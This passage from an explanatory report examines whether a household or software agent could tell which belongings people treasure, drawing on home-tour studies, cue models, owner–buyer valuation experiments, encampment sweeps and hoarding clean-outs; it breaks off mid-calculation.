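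The shared rooms did not represent everyone equally either. Women seemed to choose what was displayed there, and some men could not find three objects of their own to talk about. These men talked about their wives' things instead, to which they had only weak connections, but had plenty to say once they reached their own home studies.

In the rooms, 45 per cent of the objects stood in prominent places and another 31 per cent were on display but easier to overlook. People had put the remaining quarter away in cupboards and drawers. Some of these hidden objects were too fragile to leave out, but nearly half dated from the owner's distant past. Thirteen of the 16 participants showed or mentioned at least one box or similar collection of mementos.

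Only one person chose something digital, a set of maps they had made for cycling trips. When later asked directly about digital belongings, people spoke with strong feeling about videos and old emails. The tours are therefore little help in judging which files a software assistant could safely delete, because people might be very upset to lose an email they did not think of while walking round the house.

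### Where an estimate of 56 per cent comes from

Photographs and artwork made up 44 per cent of the objects on these tours. A stranger could reasonably suspect that someone cares about a family photograph or a child's painting. The remaining objects belonged to classes whose look does not suggest a keepsake:

28% + 20% + 8% = 56%

That is about 89 of the 159 objects. The figure is a rough guide to how often appearance alone would give an outsider little help, but it does not measure the share of valued objects that an outsider would fail to recognise. To measure that, researchers would need a full list of what the residents value, and would need outsiders to look at the same rooms and say which objects seemed to matter. Petrelli and colleagues had other aims and collected neither. Their participants each picked a few objects and may have favoured the ones with a good story.

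The sample was also narrow. The researchers recruited through acquaintances and deliberately looked for middle-class families, because the Chicago study had suggested that such people cared more about memories and relationships. Age could matter too. In Chicago, 37 per cent of grandparents named a photograph, compared with 10 per cent of children, so tours of older people's homes might have included more photographs and led to a lower estimate.

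The 56 per cent estimate is probably too low in some respects, because it treats all artwork as recognisable. Professional pictures accounted for 17 of artwork's 28 percentage points, and a bought painting looks like decoration. One woman loved a painting because her husband had chosen it for her and understood her taste so well, which nobody could tell by looking at it. If professional pictures also count as unrecognisable, the estimate rises to 73 per cent.

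Photographs can be hard cases too. *Photo mementos* (Petrelli, Bowen and Whittaker, 2014) examined the photographs from a slightly extended version of the same tours. Eight highly significant ones were out of sight in places such as wallets, boxes and the backs of wardrobes. The earlier count had classed some boxed photographs with the disused objects, so even the 44 per cent figure is imprecise.

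An agent that recognises a photograph as a keepsake may still miss part of its value. One designer had a picture of his father, who had died young. His mother had cut it badly to fit a round frame that he thought was tacky. The frame annoyed him, but it was so typical of her that he could not decide what to do about it. An agent might correctly protect the photograph but still suggest a nicer frame, because it could not see that the old one was typical of his mother.

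In other respects 56 per cent is too high, because it includes some objects that stood where a visitor would notice them, such as the framed café receipt and an old stove that one household had moved into the lounge. An outsider who suspected that every object in plain view had personal value would miss only the quarter that people had put away, but would have to suspect even everyday things like the fruit bowl. The share of the 159 objects whose value is invisible to an outsider therefore ranges from about 25 per cent to 73 per cent, depending on what we assume an outsider would recognise.

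Petrelli and colleagues came close to testing this by accident. They mention that participants' partners usually followed the tour and sometimes commented with surprise on the objects chosen. The paper doesn't count these surprises, so we can't calculate how often partners failed to recognise an object's value. But the partners shared the home and probably knew far more about its contents than a visitor would, so visitors would likely miss a good deal.

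William A. Christian Jr. (2025) came closer to a full list. After his parents died, he spent a long time with an elderly couple in Wisconsin, inventorying their possessions and the memories attached to them. He found that their things were "bound up with people in ways that did not meet the eye". One couple can't show how common this is, but comparing inventories like this with a stranger's guesses about the same rooms could help show it.

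### Boxes, lofts and cassettes

A home includes storage spaces as well as the rooms people live in. For *On Human Remains*, Kirk and Sellen visited 11 families, including young couples, parents, older couples whose children had left and a widower. The families showed them every room and pulled out things they had stored. Where lofts and garages were inaccessible, the researchers asked what was kept there. They returned a week or two later to ask why people had kept particular items.

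Families displayed some treasured things and kept others, such as inherited tools, close to where they used them. One woman still cooked with her grandmother's ladle. Much more was in what Kirk and Sellen call deep storage, places that people may open about once a year. One family had a named box in the loft for each member. The boxes held part of the engine from the father's first motorbike, a Bay City Rollers annual from the mother's childhood and their adopted children's toys.

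The toys had come with the children from their previous families. The children had outgrown them, but their mother kept them because she thought the children would one day want that link to their past. Watching the children for a year would not have revealed this, and perhaps the children themselves could not yet have said whether the toys mattered.

A semi-retired engineer's last circuit board also had personal value that an outsider could not see. It lay in a drawer for twenty years and is now in a frame. It was a memento of the engineer's working life the whole time, but an agent clearing the drawer during those years would have seen an obsolete component.

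Deep storage is not a reliable sign of affection. People used it to protect things and to keep private things private, but also to get clutter out of the way. Some kept old schoolwork because so much effort had gone into it, and some kept upsetting letters that they almost did not want but felt they had to keep. Kirk and Sellen describe this storage as a way to ease the conscience, since the owner has respected the object by keeping it and no longer has to look at it.

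Tapes have a different kind of invisible value, because their owners treasured the recordings but not the cassettes. Several households had cassettes and videotapes of childhood voices or television programmes, and one participant said they would be delighted to have the contents in digital form. Owners also worried that the cases would break and the tape would decay. Leaving such objects alone is therefore not entirely safe, because the recordings might be lost if an agent left the box untouched for another twenty years. Vinyl records needed different treatment, as some people valued their sound and sleeves as well as the music.

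The sociologist Sophie Woodward calls the contents of cupboards, drawers and attics dormant when people do not currently use them, or never have. *Dormant Things*, Woodward's description of the research project, explains that people put some of these things away carefully and set others aside to think about later, then often forget them. Some are loved and others are just there. A later chapter, *What is in your drawers?* (2026), focuses on objects that are neither special nor in use. Other people often see them as signs of wastefulness or a failure to declutter, but Woodward argues that keeping them lets people have hope and be less wasteful. A jar of odd screws could fit that description. Its owner might be annoyed to lose it because they could still use the screws, not because of the jar's past.

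Families also have things whose importance they have not settled. Swan, Taylor and Harper (2008), in *Making place for clutter and other ideas of home*, studied the bowls and drawers where families put miscellaneous items and found that the contents had an ambiguous status in the home for various reasons. If a family has not decided whether an object matters, an outsider's judgement of it cannot be right or wrong, and counting the object as either treasured or worthless would distort any estimate of how often outsiders miss personal value.

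The person who values a stored object may not live in the house. Research by Kate Boyer at Cardiff University drew on two rounds of interviews with eight middle-class British parents who stored their grown-up children's belongings. The children lacked space of their own, so their things stayed in lofts, cupboards and self-storage units. An agent could observe the parents for years without seeing the owner touch any of these things, and the parents might not be able to say which boxes their child would want back.

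### A few cherished things among thousands

An agent also has to tell the objects that matter apart from everything else. *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century* (2012), a book by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), shows how many other objects a home can contain. Between 2001 and 2005, the team photographed the homes of 32 families in and around Los Angeles, all with two working parents and school-age children. Trained coders then counted the objects visible in the photographs, estimating the numbers of abundant things such as books and toys.

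In the first home counted, two bedrooms and the living room contained 2,260 visible objects. The whole house measured only 980 square feet (about 91 square metres). The count excluded anything in a drawer, box or cabinet, or behind something else, which is where people on the home tours kept a quarter of their chosen objects.

The researchers noticed that families with crowded refrigerator doors tended to have crowded houses. The main rooms held an average of 1,448 visible objects in the six homes with the fullest doors and 322 in the seven with the barest. The relationship was not statistically significant, but the averages give an idea of how much homes differ.

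Suppose that two adults lived in the first home and each named ten cherished objects, about as many as each person chose on the tours by Petrelli and colleagues. If all of these were visible in the three rooms, they would make up

20 ÷ 2,260 ≈ 0.9%

of the objects there. This mixes figures from two different studies, and the tours asked for only a few objects per room, so the true share could be several times higher. But even 100 cherished objects would make up only 4.4 per cent.

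When valued objects are this rare, we cannot judge an agent by its miss rate alone. An agent that recognised 18 of the 20 cherished objects and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the other 2,240 would miss just two cherished objects, but it would also flag 112 ordinary ones, so about six in every seven objects on its list would be mistakes. An agent that flagged everything would have a miss rate of zero but be no use for tidying.

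Photographs make the task easier in some homes than in others. The Los Angeles families displayed an average of 85 each, and every home had at least ten. A rule to leave photographs alone would protect all of them with little downside. It would protect much less elsewhere, because the team's collaborators found such displays were rare in the Swedish, Italian and Peruvian homes they studied. In Naples, families seldom displayed photographs of living relatives and kept pictures of ancestors mainly in outdoor shrines. The share of objects that looked like possible keepsakes, 44 per cent on the home tours, might therefore be much smaller in another country.

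One Los Angeles mother had a shadeless lamp that had belonged to her beloved grandmother, Sydney. In the same house, researchers counted 97 things on the refrigerator and 165 Beanie Babies on a display shelf in a girl's bedroom. An agent looking for something to replace would probably have started with the lamp.

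## Which visible cues point to personal value, and how reliable are they?

The family had kept the lamp even though it had no shade, which gave a careful observer a clue that it might have personal value. They might have kept it out of love for the grandmother, or they might not have got round to buying a shade. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception until the 1950s, devised a model that fits guesses like this.

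### Brunswik's lens

In Brunswik's lens model, an observer cannot see the quality they want to judge, so they infer it from cues. A cue's validity is how strongly it correlates with the hidden quality, which is separate from how much the observer relies on it. A date pencilled on the underside of a pebble may be a highly valid cue that nobody notices because nobody turns the pebble over. A visitor may assume that the most expensive vase in a room is the most treasured, though price may have little or no validity as a cue.

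In the 1960s, psychologists turned the model into an equation. Without a further term for patterns that a weighted sum of cues can't capture, it is

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

where r is the correlation between the observer's judgements and the truth (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Rₑ is how well the best possible weighting of the cues predicts the hidden quality, Rₛ is how consistently the observer applies their own weighting, and G is how well the two weightings match.

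If Rₑ were 0.4 for personal value, an observer with Rₛ = 0.9 and G = 0.8 would reach a correlation of about 0.29, and an observer who used the same cues perfectly would reach only 0.4. Nobody has measured Rₑ for personal value. If it is low, teaching an agent to weigh the cues better will soon stop helping.

### Eight cues and how they mislead

Most of the evidence on individual cues comes from home tours, such as those by Kirk and Sellen and by Petrelli and colleagues. In *Memory Probes*, Tsai and van den Hoven studied the marks that daily use leaves on cherished objects, and the magazine Monocle interviewed a bicycle repairer in Munich. All of this evidence concerns things that people value, so it can show that treasured objects sometimes carry a cue. But a cue's validity also depends on how often it appears on ordinary objects, which these sources can't show.

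*Revealing the meaning of home possessions* (Keyte, 2024) describes an exhibition whose visitors contributed presents they had never wanted but had kept, either as the objects themselves or as photographs or sketches. The archive grew to 72 objects, images and recorded stories. Many contributors disliked the present but felt compelled to keep it. The exhibition asked for such presents, so it can't show how common they are, but they are a plausible source of false alarms.

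| Cue | Evidence | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | About three-quarters of the objects chosen on the tours by Petrelli and colleagues were on view | A disliked present, on the mantelpiece because the giver visits | A trombone in a basement chest |
| Placement near the bed | On the same tours, 59% of very happy memories belonged to objects in bedrooms and studies | A phone charger | A grandmother's ladle in the kitchen |
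| Protective wrapping | Some participants put valued china and glass away because it was fragile | New wine glasses in tissue paper | A dead father's car keys among the children's toys |
| Repair | Some customers of the Munich shop in Monocle will spend €1,000 on restoring a father's bicycle | A washing machine that was cheaper to mend than to replace | The mug from the London years, still broken |
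| Inscriptions and names | Kirk and Sellen found notes on the backs of family photographs | A child's name in a school jumper | Unlabelled stones from family holidays |
| Careful handling | Petrelli and colleagues saw owners caress objects while talking about them | A slow, steady grip on a sharp knife | A memento box that its owner opens once a year |
| Wear | Tsai and van den Hoven treat marks of daily use as prompts to memory | A scratched chopping board | A baby's first socks, hardly worn |
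| Useless yet kept | A fifth of the objects chosen on the tours had a function but were not in regular use | Boxes of junk that nobody has had time to sort | A grandmother's teapot in daily use |

The charger, the knife and similar household items in the false-alarm column are illustrations, not findings.

People decide what to display partly with other people in mind. Kirk and Sellen found that families thought about who was "on display" in their homes and made sure that important relatives and friends were equally represented. A photograph of one uncle might therefore be on the wall because there was already one of the other. In a review of research on physical traces, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) explain that people expect others to draw conclusions from objects and so use objects to send messages, for example by putting a small item on a seat to show that it is taken. In the same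 way, someone can keep an unwanted vase on the mantelpiece as a message to an aunt.

In an interview with Big Think, the psychologist Sam Gosling suggested comparing public rooms with private ones. If the learned books are in the living room and the trashy ones are in the bedroom, the learned ones may be there to impress people. Gosling would also check whether anyone had thumbed through them or written in the margins. A household agent could make the same comparison, but a well-thumbed book is better evidence that someone reads it than that they would refuse to swap it for another copy.

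Being in a private room is a weaker cue than the 59 per cent figure suggests, because about 49 per cent of all the objects chosen on the tours by Petrelli and colleagues were in personal rooms. Objects with very happy memories were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to be in personal rooms as chosen objects overall. For objects with sad memories, of which 67 per cent were in personal rooms, the ratio was about 1.4. The researchers compared kinds of room and did not record how far objects were from the bed, so any special importance of the bedside table is a guess.

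Wrapping or hiding an object can be a sign of pain as well as affection. In a doctoral thesis, Stevens (2025) uses the term "shadow objects" for things that people hide for reasons including a connection to difficult relationships. An agent that found a carefully wrapped parcel at the back of a wardrobe would have good reason to leave it there rather than bring it out as a pleasant surprise.

The opposite mistake is to take rough treatment as a sign of indifference. One parent on the tours by Petrelli and colleagues let the children play with their late grandfather's car keys, because they were disappointed that they had never known him. The children left the keys on the lawn, and the parent ran over them with a mower. The parent said this was better than leaving the keys in a cupboard. A robot gardener that found the keys in the grass could reasonably have judged from their appearance that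 they were scrap.

Kirk and Sellen found inscriptions more often on things that people kept for relatives or friends than on things they kept for themselves, presumably because owners don't need a label to remind them of their own past. Families can also share a memory without writing it down. One family had a rule never to leave a beach on holiday without a heart-shaped stone. Nothing written on the stones explains the rule, though someone who saw several together might guess that they were a collection.

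Repair is stronger evidence of personal value when it costs more than the object's use or price would justify. But it can come very late. The repairer in Monocle describes customers who bring in a parent's dusty bicycle after it has spent decades in a cellar. Until then, an agent would have seen a dusty bicycle and no repair to suggest that anyone valued it.

Wear mostly shows that people have used an object, and they wear out plenty of things they don't care about. When a worn object does matter, the damage may be part of the reason. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes a bloodstained shirt from the 1916 Rising that conservators would leave stained, because cleaning it would erase its connection with the event.

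### What strangers can read in a room

The research closest to testing whether strangers can spot treasured objects is about personality. Gosling and colleagues (2002), in *A room with a cue*, used the lens model to test what people could learn about someone from their room alone. In the first study, eight observers looked round 94 offices and rated each occupant's personality. In the second, seven observers did the same for 83 bedrooms. The researchers then compared the observers' average ratings with how the occupants and people who knew them had described the occupants' personalities.

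| Trait | Correlation, offices | Correlation, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Emotional stability | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | −0.04 | 0.20 |

Observers judged openness, which covers curiosity and a taste for new ideas, most accurately, especially in bedrooms. They could tell almost nothing about agreeableness from an office. These figures are based on averages of several people's ratings, which cancel out some of their separate errors, so a single visitor would probably do worse.

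The observers tended to agree with each other, but that doesn't prove they were accurate, since people can share a mistaken belief about what a cue means. Gosling and colleagues found that stereotypes about sex and race accounted for part of both the agreement and the accuracy. An observer might guess from the room that a woman lived there, then rate her as having the personality they expected of a woman. That rating can be correct even if the observer learned nothing about her as an individual.

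An agent could take the same shortcut with possessions. It might protect an old woman's china cups because it expects old women to love china, and give her grandson's identical cups to a charity shop. Even if that expectation were right on average, the agent would be wrong about a grandson who loved his cups.

The correlation of 0.65 for openness does not indicate how well anyone could recognise a keepsake, because the study measured personality, not attachment. A whole room contains hundreds of small signs of whether its occupant is tidy or curious, so one misleading object makes little difference. But a household agent judging a single cup may have only one ambiguous cue, or none.

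### What buyers think owners want

Observers may also misjudge what an object is worth to its owner because they rely on what it would be worth to themselves. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, tested this in five experiments with Cornell University students. In the first, they gave a university mug to 31 of 61 students. The owners named the lowest price they would accept, and the others named the highest price they would pay. Each group then guessed the other's average.

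Owners and buyers each thought the other's price was closer to their own than it was. Owners wanted an average of $5.40, but buyers guessed they would want $4.06. Buyers were willing to pay $1.56, but owners guessed they would pay $2.93. Students who had already learned about the endowment effect in lectures, from an almost identical experiment with mugs, guessed no better than the others.

The second experiment, with 43 students, tested whether people had guessed poorly because they hadn't tried or because they had stuck too closely to the price they had written down for themselves. Offering some students $2 for an accurate guess did not improve accuracy, and neither did asking some to guess before they named their own price.

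In the third experiment, the mistake cost people money. Van Boven and colleagues assigned 26 students to be mug owners and 26 to be buyers' agents. Each agent had $10 from an imaginary buyer and could make one offer for an owner's mug. If the owner accepted, the agent kept the rest of the $10; if not, the agent got nothing. Agents offered $4.92 on average, while owners wanted $6.83, and only 19 per cent of the offers succeeded.

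An agent should offer less than the full $10, because a successful low offer leaves more change. The researchers therefore worked out which single offer would have earned the most. It was $6.50, which 16 of the 26 owners would have accepted, leaving $3.50 each time:

16/26 × $3.50 ≈ $2.15

The agents earned an average of $0.75. They lost about $1.40 each by misjudging the owners, nearly two-thirds of what they could have made.

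Many agents thought the owners were greedy, and one shouted insults at them. In the fourth experiment, with 42 students, people who had failed to make a deal rated greed a more likely explanation than the effect of owning a mug, by 5.34 to 4.17 on a seven-point scale. About half of the agents had first imagined owning the mug and written down what they would sell it for. This did not improve their offers, because they underestimated how much owners valued the mug, imagining a price of $5.45 when real owners wanted $7.38.

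Actually owning a mug helped more. In the fifth experiment, all 54 students were agents, and 29 of them received a mug to keep. Those 29 offered an average of $6.24 for somebody else's mug, while the agents without one offered $5.36. *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2001) describes how hard it is for people to learn about the effect, and how misunderstanding it can lead to hostility.

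Like the earlier mug experiments, these tested the effect of brief ownership, not personal value. Owners may also have asked for more partly to avoid a bad deal, which has little to do with attachment. Still, people who misjudge the effect of owning something for a few minutes are unlikely to reliably judge the effect of owning it for twenty years.

If an agent corrected for this by adding a flat amount to its estimate for everything a person owns, the right amount would vary between households. *For Whom Is Parting With Possessions More Painful?* found a smaller gap between owners' and buyers' valuations among East Asians than among Westerners in experiments with a mug and a box of chocolates. A flat addition would also not help the agent distinguish a treasured mug from the other mugs in the cupboard.

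### From crumbs to motives

People seem to be more systematic when they work out what somebody did from the traces left behind. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022), 40 participants saw 23 plans of a small room. Each plan had up to three doors, three corners a person might have been heading for, and a pile of cookie crumbs the person had dropped on the way. Participants judged which door the person had used and which corner they wanted to reach.

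The researchers compared these judgements with a model that reconstructs the person's path. For a scene s, a door d, a goal g and a possible path t, it calculates

P(d, g | s) ∝ P(d, g) × Σₜ P(s | t) × P(t | d, g)

The first term is how likely that door and goal were before anyone saw the crumbs. The model then calculates how likely each path from the door to the goal would be to leave crumbs in that spot, giving more weight to efficient paths. It adds these up, so a door and a goal become more probable if many efficient paths between them pass through the crumbs.

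The model's answers correlated at 0.94 with the participants' average judgements. A simpler rule based on surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner, reached only 0.49. In a follow-up, 160 people also saw which doors or corners the person had chosen on nine earlier visits. They combined this history with the crumbs much as the model did, with a correlation of 0.91. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger report in *What happened here?* that children can also infer actions from indirect physical evidence.

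These correlations measure how closely the model matched people's judgements, not how often people were right about real events. The task was also much simpler than the one a household agent would face, because participants knew that there were only three possible goals and that the person had walked straight to one of them. A household agent isn't given a list of the possible reasons for keeping a broken mug.

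If the mug has a line of glue round its handle, an observer can be fairly sure that somebody mended it, but much less sure why. They might have loved the mug, disliked waste or had the glue out already. Knowing the household's history would help the observer judge the reason, as the nine earlier visits helped in the experiment. For example, if the same person mends every cheap plate that breaks, the glue is poor evidence that this mug is special.

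Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people usually take an orderly arrangement as a sign that somebody has been there, but that this tendency can disappear, or even reverse, when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. Similarly, a cue in a home is weaker evidence of personal value when something else could explain it. A pebble wrapped in tissue paper is therefore better evidence than a wrapped wine glass, because the glass's fragility is enough to explain the wrapping.

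### How far a cue should move an agent's estimate

A cue should therefore raise an agent's estimate of personal value most when use, price, fragility and decoration cannot explain it. A frame around a café receipt is a strong cue, and so is the restoration of an old bicycle for more than a new one would cost. A handwritten note that connects an object to a person or an occasion also deserves a lot of weight, but a name that only shows who owns a jumper deserves little. Careful handling is stronger evidence if the object is cheap and sturdy and the person handles it that way repeatedly.

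Display and placement in a bedroom should raise an agent's estimate of personal value moderately at most. They should raise it more for a golf tee than for a painting or an alarm clock, because paintings are normally displayed and alarm clocks are normally kept in bedrooms. Wear and lack of use are weak evidence on their own because so many ordinary things are worn or idle. An agent also can't treat the cues as fully independent evidence, since someone who frames a photograph, for example, will usually hang it up too.

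The absence of a strong cue should change the estimate much less than its presence. Suppose that a home contains 1,000 objects, of which 10 are treasured, and that 2 of the treasured objects and 10 of the other 990 carry a handwritten note. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rare cue behaves. Among the objects with a note, the share that somebody treasures is

2 ÷ 12 ≈ 17%

and among those without a note it is

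8 ÷ 988 ≈ 0.8%

A note raises the probability that an object is treasured from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, but the absence of a note lowers it only to 0.8 per cent. Eight of the ten treasured objects have no note, so an agent that treated a missing note as permission to discard things would put most of the household's treasures at risk.

Finding an object stored out of sight could lower an agent's estimate of its personal value more than finding no note with it, because homes keep most of their cutlery, cables and spare bedding in cupboards. But the tours probably undercounted valued objects that were out of sight, since people chose objects while walking round rooms and most of them also had a memento box somewhere. An agent that searches a drawer and finds no frame, inscription or sign of repair still doesn't know whether the owner would miss what is in it.

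## What happens when people sort or clear someone else's belongings?

Cleaning crews, landlords, therapists and adult children often have to clear someone else's belongings. Sometimes they throw away things the owner would never have given up, and sometimes they leave so much that the home is dangerous to live in. People who do this work have adopted rules to limit these mistakes. A household agent could borrow many of them, but only some are based on more than custom.

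### What city crews throw away

City workers in the United States regularly clear away the tents and belongings of people who live outside, in operations commonly called sweeps. In 2024, the news organisation ProPublica obtained storage records from 14 cities and spoke to 135 people who had been through sweeps. Its reporters also gave people cards to describe what they had lost, and many of these cards appear in *I Have Lost Everything*.

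Rendi Weber kept her mother's ashes on a table in her tent in Seattle, with a label that began "In loving memory" and gave her mother's name. She came back to find everything gone. In Phoenix, Mary Yahner lost her children's baby shoes, which she had carried since she became homeless. A man in Los Angeles lost the tools he earned his living with, including some his late father had given him. These people chose to tell reporters about their losses, so their accounts can't show how often crews destroy keepsakes. Cities also dispute some details. When Teresa Stratton said she had lost her husband's ashes, Portland officials replied that they saw no urn in the crew's photographs, but that workers could have thrown the ashes away, depending on how she had stored them.

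Official rules for clearing camps usually tell crews to keep personal property and discard rubbish, but they define both by what a stranger can see. *ORS 195.505 Elements of camp removal policies*, an Oregon statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines personal property as anything that a person can reasonably identify as somebody's and that has "apparent value or utility". It lets crews immediately discard items that have neither or are insanitary. The City of Seattle defines garbage as any item with no apparent utility in its present condition. Read literally, these tests overlook personal value that a stranger can't see. Baby shoes in a tent without a baby have no apparent utility, for example, and neither do ashes.

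The City of Seattle's rules partly make up for this by listing examples of personal property, including photographs, jewellery and personal papers. A list like this protects a photograph even if the worker doesn't know who is in it. It would not protect the baby shoes, and it protects nothing if nobody looks through the belongings. The Marshall Project (2025) describes a crew that threw away a woman's album of pictures of the four children she had given up for adoption. Weber's label was about as clear a cue as an object can carry, so better recognition would not have saved the ashes if the crew was clearing everything in the tent.

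Los Angeles applied an even simpler test, based on size, to homeless people's belongings. According to RWG Law's *Los Angeles Blocked from Seizing and Destroying Homeless Individuals' "Bulky Items"*, the city treated almost anything too big for a household bin as a "bulky item" that it did not have to store, except tents, bicycles, wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. Workers often threw bulky items straight into a compactor. Workers could easily agree on which items were too big, but size doesn't show how much an owner would miss them. A judge stopped the city from enforcing the rule in April 2020 (Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles, *Judge Orders City of Los Angeles to Stop Seizing and Destroying*, 2020).

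### Storage that rarely leads to a return

People can lose their belongings even when a city stores them instead of destroying them. The City of Portland promises to keep personal property for at least 30 days after clearing a homeless encampment. But *Cities say they store property taken from homeless encampments*, a ProPublica report republished by LAist, found that owners in Portland reclaimed stored property only 4 per cent of the time over a recent year. In San Francisco, the figure was about 12 per cent over 18 months. Some owners may not have wanted their things back, but many told reporters that they had no phone, no transport or no idea where to go.

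Other cities rarely stored anything. San Diego removed more than 3,000 camps in 2023 and recorded storing belongings 19 times. Seattle removed nearly 1,000 in six months and stored belongings from 55.

In Portland, crews use clear bags for things to be stored and black bags for things going to landfill. A pregnant woman named Stephenie took several buses to the warehouse to collect her clear bags. Her purse, her engagement ring and the notes from her late fiancé were not in them. She said it was traumatising "to have that decided by somebody else who doesn't even know me".

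Putting an object in storage makes its removal reversible only if the owner learns of it, can reach the object and finds it still there. A software assistant that moved old files to a recycling folder for 30 days would offer little protection to an owner who didn't know about it.

### What the courts have added

In February 2026, Judge Dale Fischer ruled for the residents in the long-running Los Angeles case over bulky items because the city had destroyed, altered or fabricated evidence, according to LAist's *Federal judge rules against LA in homeless property seizure lawsuit*. More than 90 per cent of the 144 clean-ups the court examined had problematic documents. City employees had rewritten some reports to change the reason for a seizure, for example by adding "biohazards". The judgment accepted the residents' allegations without a trial, so it does not establish how often crews misjudged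 particular objects. It does show that a record of discarded belongings offers little protection if the people who discarded them can edit it afterwards.

The exception for hazards matters because almost every set of rules has one. In a San Francisco case, a judge wrote that the city had not told workers how to distinguish unattended property from abandoned property, or from property mixed with biohazards. Making these distinctions seemed to cause the most disputes. According to ArcaMax, the Los Angeles residents' lawyers proposed a narrower exception, under which crews could destroy something as hazardous only if it was substantially likely to cause significant harm immediately. For everything else, the city would have to give 24 hours' notice, provide an itemised list and store the property for 90 days.

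Owners do not always win legal claims over their belongings. Ali (2026), in *Unhoused woman loses legal battle against B.C. city*, reports that a woman lost her claim against Victoria, British Columbia, over belongings that the city had impounded. Even a successful claim may produce only money, which can replace a bed but not an urn of ashes. In November 2026, Baltimore set aside more than $11 million for tenants whose belongings were lost or damaged during evictions, as Miller (2026) reports in *Baltimore to pay $11 million to tenants who lost property during eviction*.

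### When everything stays

A household agent could avoid all these losses by never discarding anything, but the clutter could eventually make rooms unusable. This happens in some homes of people with hoarding disorder, a mental health condition in which people find it very hard to discard possessions, whatever their worth, because they feel a need to save them. Iriss' *Hoarding Disorder* (2026), a review for social services, explains that clutter is clinically significant only if it causes distress and impairment by making living spaces unusable, so a loft full of labelled boxes above a working kitchen would not qualify.

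The best evidence on emptying hoarded homes comes from *Clean-outs as a strategy for community agencies to address hoarding* (Kysow, Woody and Bratiotis, 2024). It draws on interviews with 65 people who had taken part in clean-outs, which are fast clearances that remove a large amount of clutter, usually within a month. Each interviewee described one recent client. Two-thirds of the clients were over 65, and most lived alone.

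The reasons for the clean-out included unsafe conditions, such as blocked exits or flammable things near a stove, in 86 per cent of cases, poor sanitation in 60 per cent and pests in 51 per cent. In some homes, people could sit only on the bed or the toilet seat. These cases were all serious enough for a clean-out, so the percentages don't describe everyone who hoards. But they show that keeping things can leave people unable to use their kitchen or bathroom, make a fall more likely and block the way out in a fire. In Britain, the Chief Fire Officers Association linked hoarding to a disproportionate number of deaths in fires.

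Clean-outs reduced these dangers. On average, they removed more than half the clutter, and 77 per cent of the providers thought they had helped a great deal with health and safety. Of 41 clients at risk of eviction, 27 kept their homes. The providers were partly judging their own work, but some safety improvements, such as being able to open a door, are fairly easy to check.

In 58 per cent of cases, the providers thought the clean-out had not really helped with the hoarding itself or had made it worse. The report says almost 70 per cent of clients seemed at least somewhat distressed, although its own breakdown adds up to about 75 per cent. One provider said of a client, "She felt like we were throwing her whole life away."

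### Whether to clear and what to lose

In 62 per cent of these cases, someone other than the client decided to have a clean-out. Yet 75 per cent of clients helped to sort their own possessions. Someone else can therefore decide that a hallway must be clear while the owner still chooses what leaves it. Kysow, Woody and Bratiotis recommend this division in *A Client-Centered Approach to Hoarding Clean-Outs*, with the team setting targets for dangerous areas and the client deciding which things go.

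Clients seemed less distressed when they were more involved in the decisions. This supports the recommendation but does not prove that it works. People who agree to a clean-out may be calmer from the start, and the providers could only report how clients appeared to feel. The researchers also tried to recruit clients but had trouble finding enough willing to take part.

Guidance on treating hoarding is stricter than the rules for clean-outs. In their guide, Gail Steketee and Randy Frost tell therapists not to touch or remove anything without the client's explicit permission. Therapy is meant to help clients make their own decisions about discarding, and they would lose that practice if the therapist decided for them. MSD Manuals' *Hoarding Disorder* describes cognitive behavioural therapy adapted to hoarding as the usual first treatment, although trials have had mixed results.

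When there is no major danger and no outside pressure such as a threatened eviction, Kysow and colleagues' toolkit lets a capable adult decide whether to accept help. If the person refuses, the service should explain the risks and go no further. When there is serious danger but still time, the toolkit recommends gradual sorting. It reserves a clean-out for cases with an urgent, fixed deadline. Even then, the team should explain what it plans to do and not disguise it as a "spring clean", because people can't consent to something they haven't been told about. They can also change their minds halfway through.

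The claim that clean-outs never last is less well supported than its frequent repetition suggests. The International OCD Foundation's *Addressing Housing Issues* warns that clean-outs usually do not work and that clutter eventually returns. A guide by the Hoarding Best Practice Committee puts the relapse rate without behavioural treatment at "near 100%", citing Christiana Bratiotis. But Bratiotis also co-wrote the 2024 survey, which calls the long-term outcomes unknown. Contractors and fire inspectors rarely return to a home after the job, so few people who clear homes find out what happens next.

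### How people let go

*Older Consumers' Disposition of Special Possessions* (Price, Arnould and Curasi, 2000) examined how older people pass on things that matter to them. It found that their decisions about who should have an object, when and how depended on each other. For example, a woman who gives her granddaughter a ring now can tell her its story and see her wear it, but has to do without it. If she leaves it in her will, she keeps the ring for longer but may never tell the story.

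People can care where their belongings go even when they sell them. The anthropologist Gretchen Herrmann (1997) saw people at garage sales lower their prices to attract the right buyer. John Lastovicka and Karen Fernandez (2005) found that some sellers looked for buyers who shared their values. One client in the clean-out survey was sad that the pandemic prevented her things from going to charity, though she was not sad about the clean-out itself. An agent with permission to "get rid of" a sewing box might therefore do something the owner never agreed to if it took the box to the tip.

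A photograph can also make it easier to let go of a belonging. Karen Winterich told Ohio State News, in *Scientists find clever way to help you de-clutter your home*, that she had kept an old pair of basketball shorts only for the memory of beating a rival school. In *Keeping the memory but not the possession*, Winterich, Reczek and Irwin (2017) tested whether other people would feel the same.

Their field experiment took place in six halls of residence at Pennsylvania State University, which housed 797 students. MinnPost (2017) gives the details. Posters in three halls asked students not to pack up their sentimental clutter but to keep a photo of it and then donate it. In the other three, the slogan asked them just to collect the items and donate them. Students in the halls with the photo slogan gave 613 items and the others gave 533, so the difference was

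(613 − 533) ÷ 533 ≈ 15%

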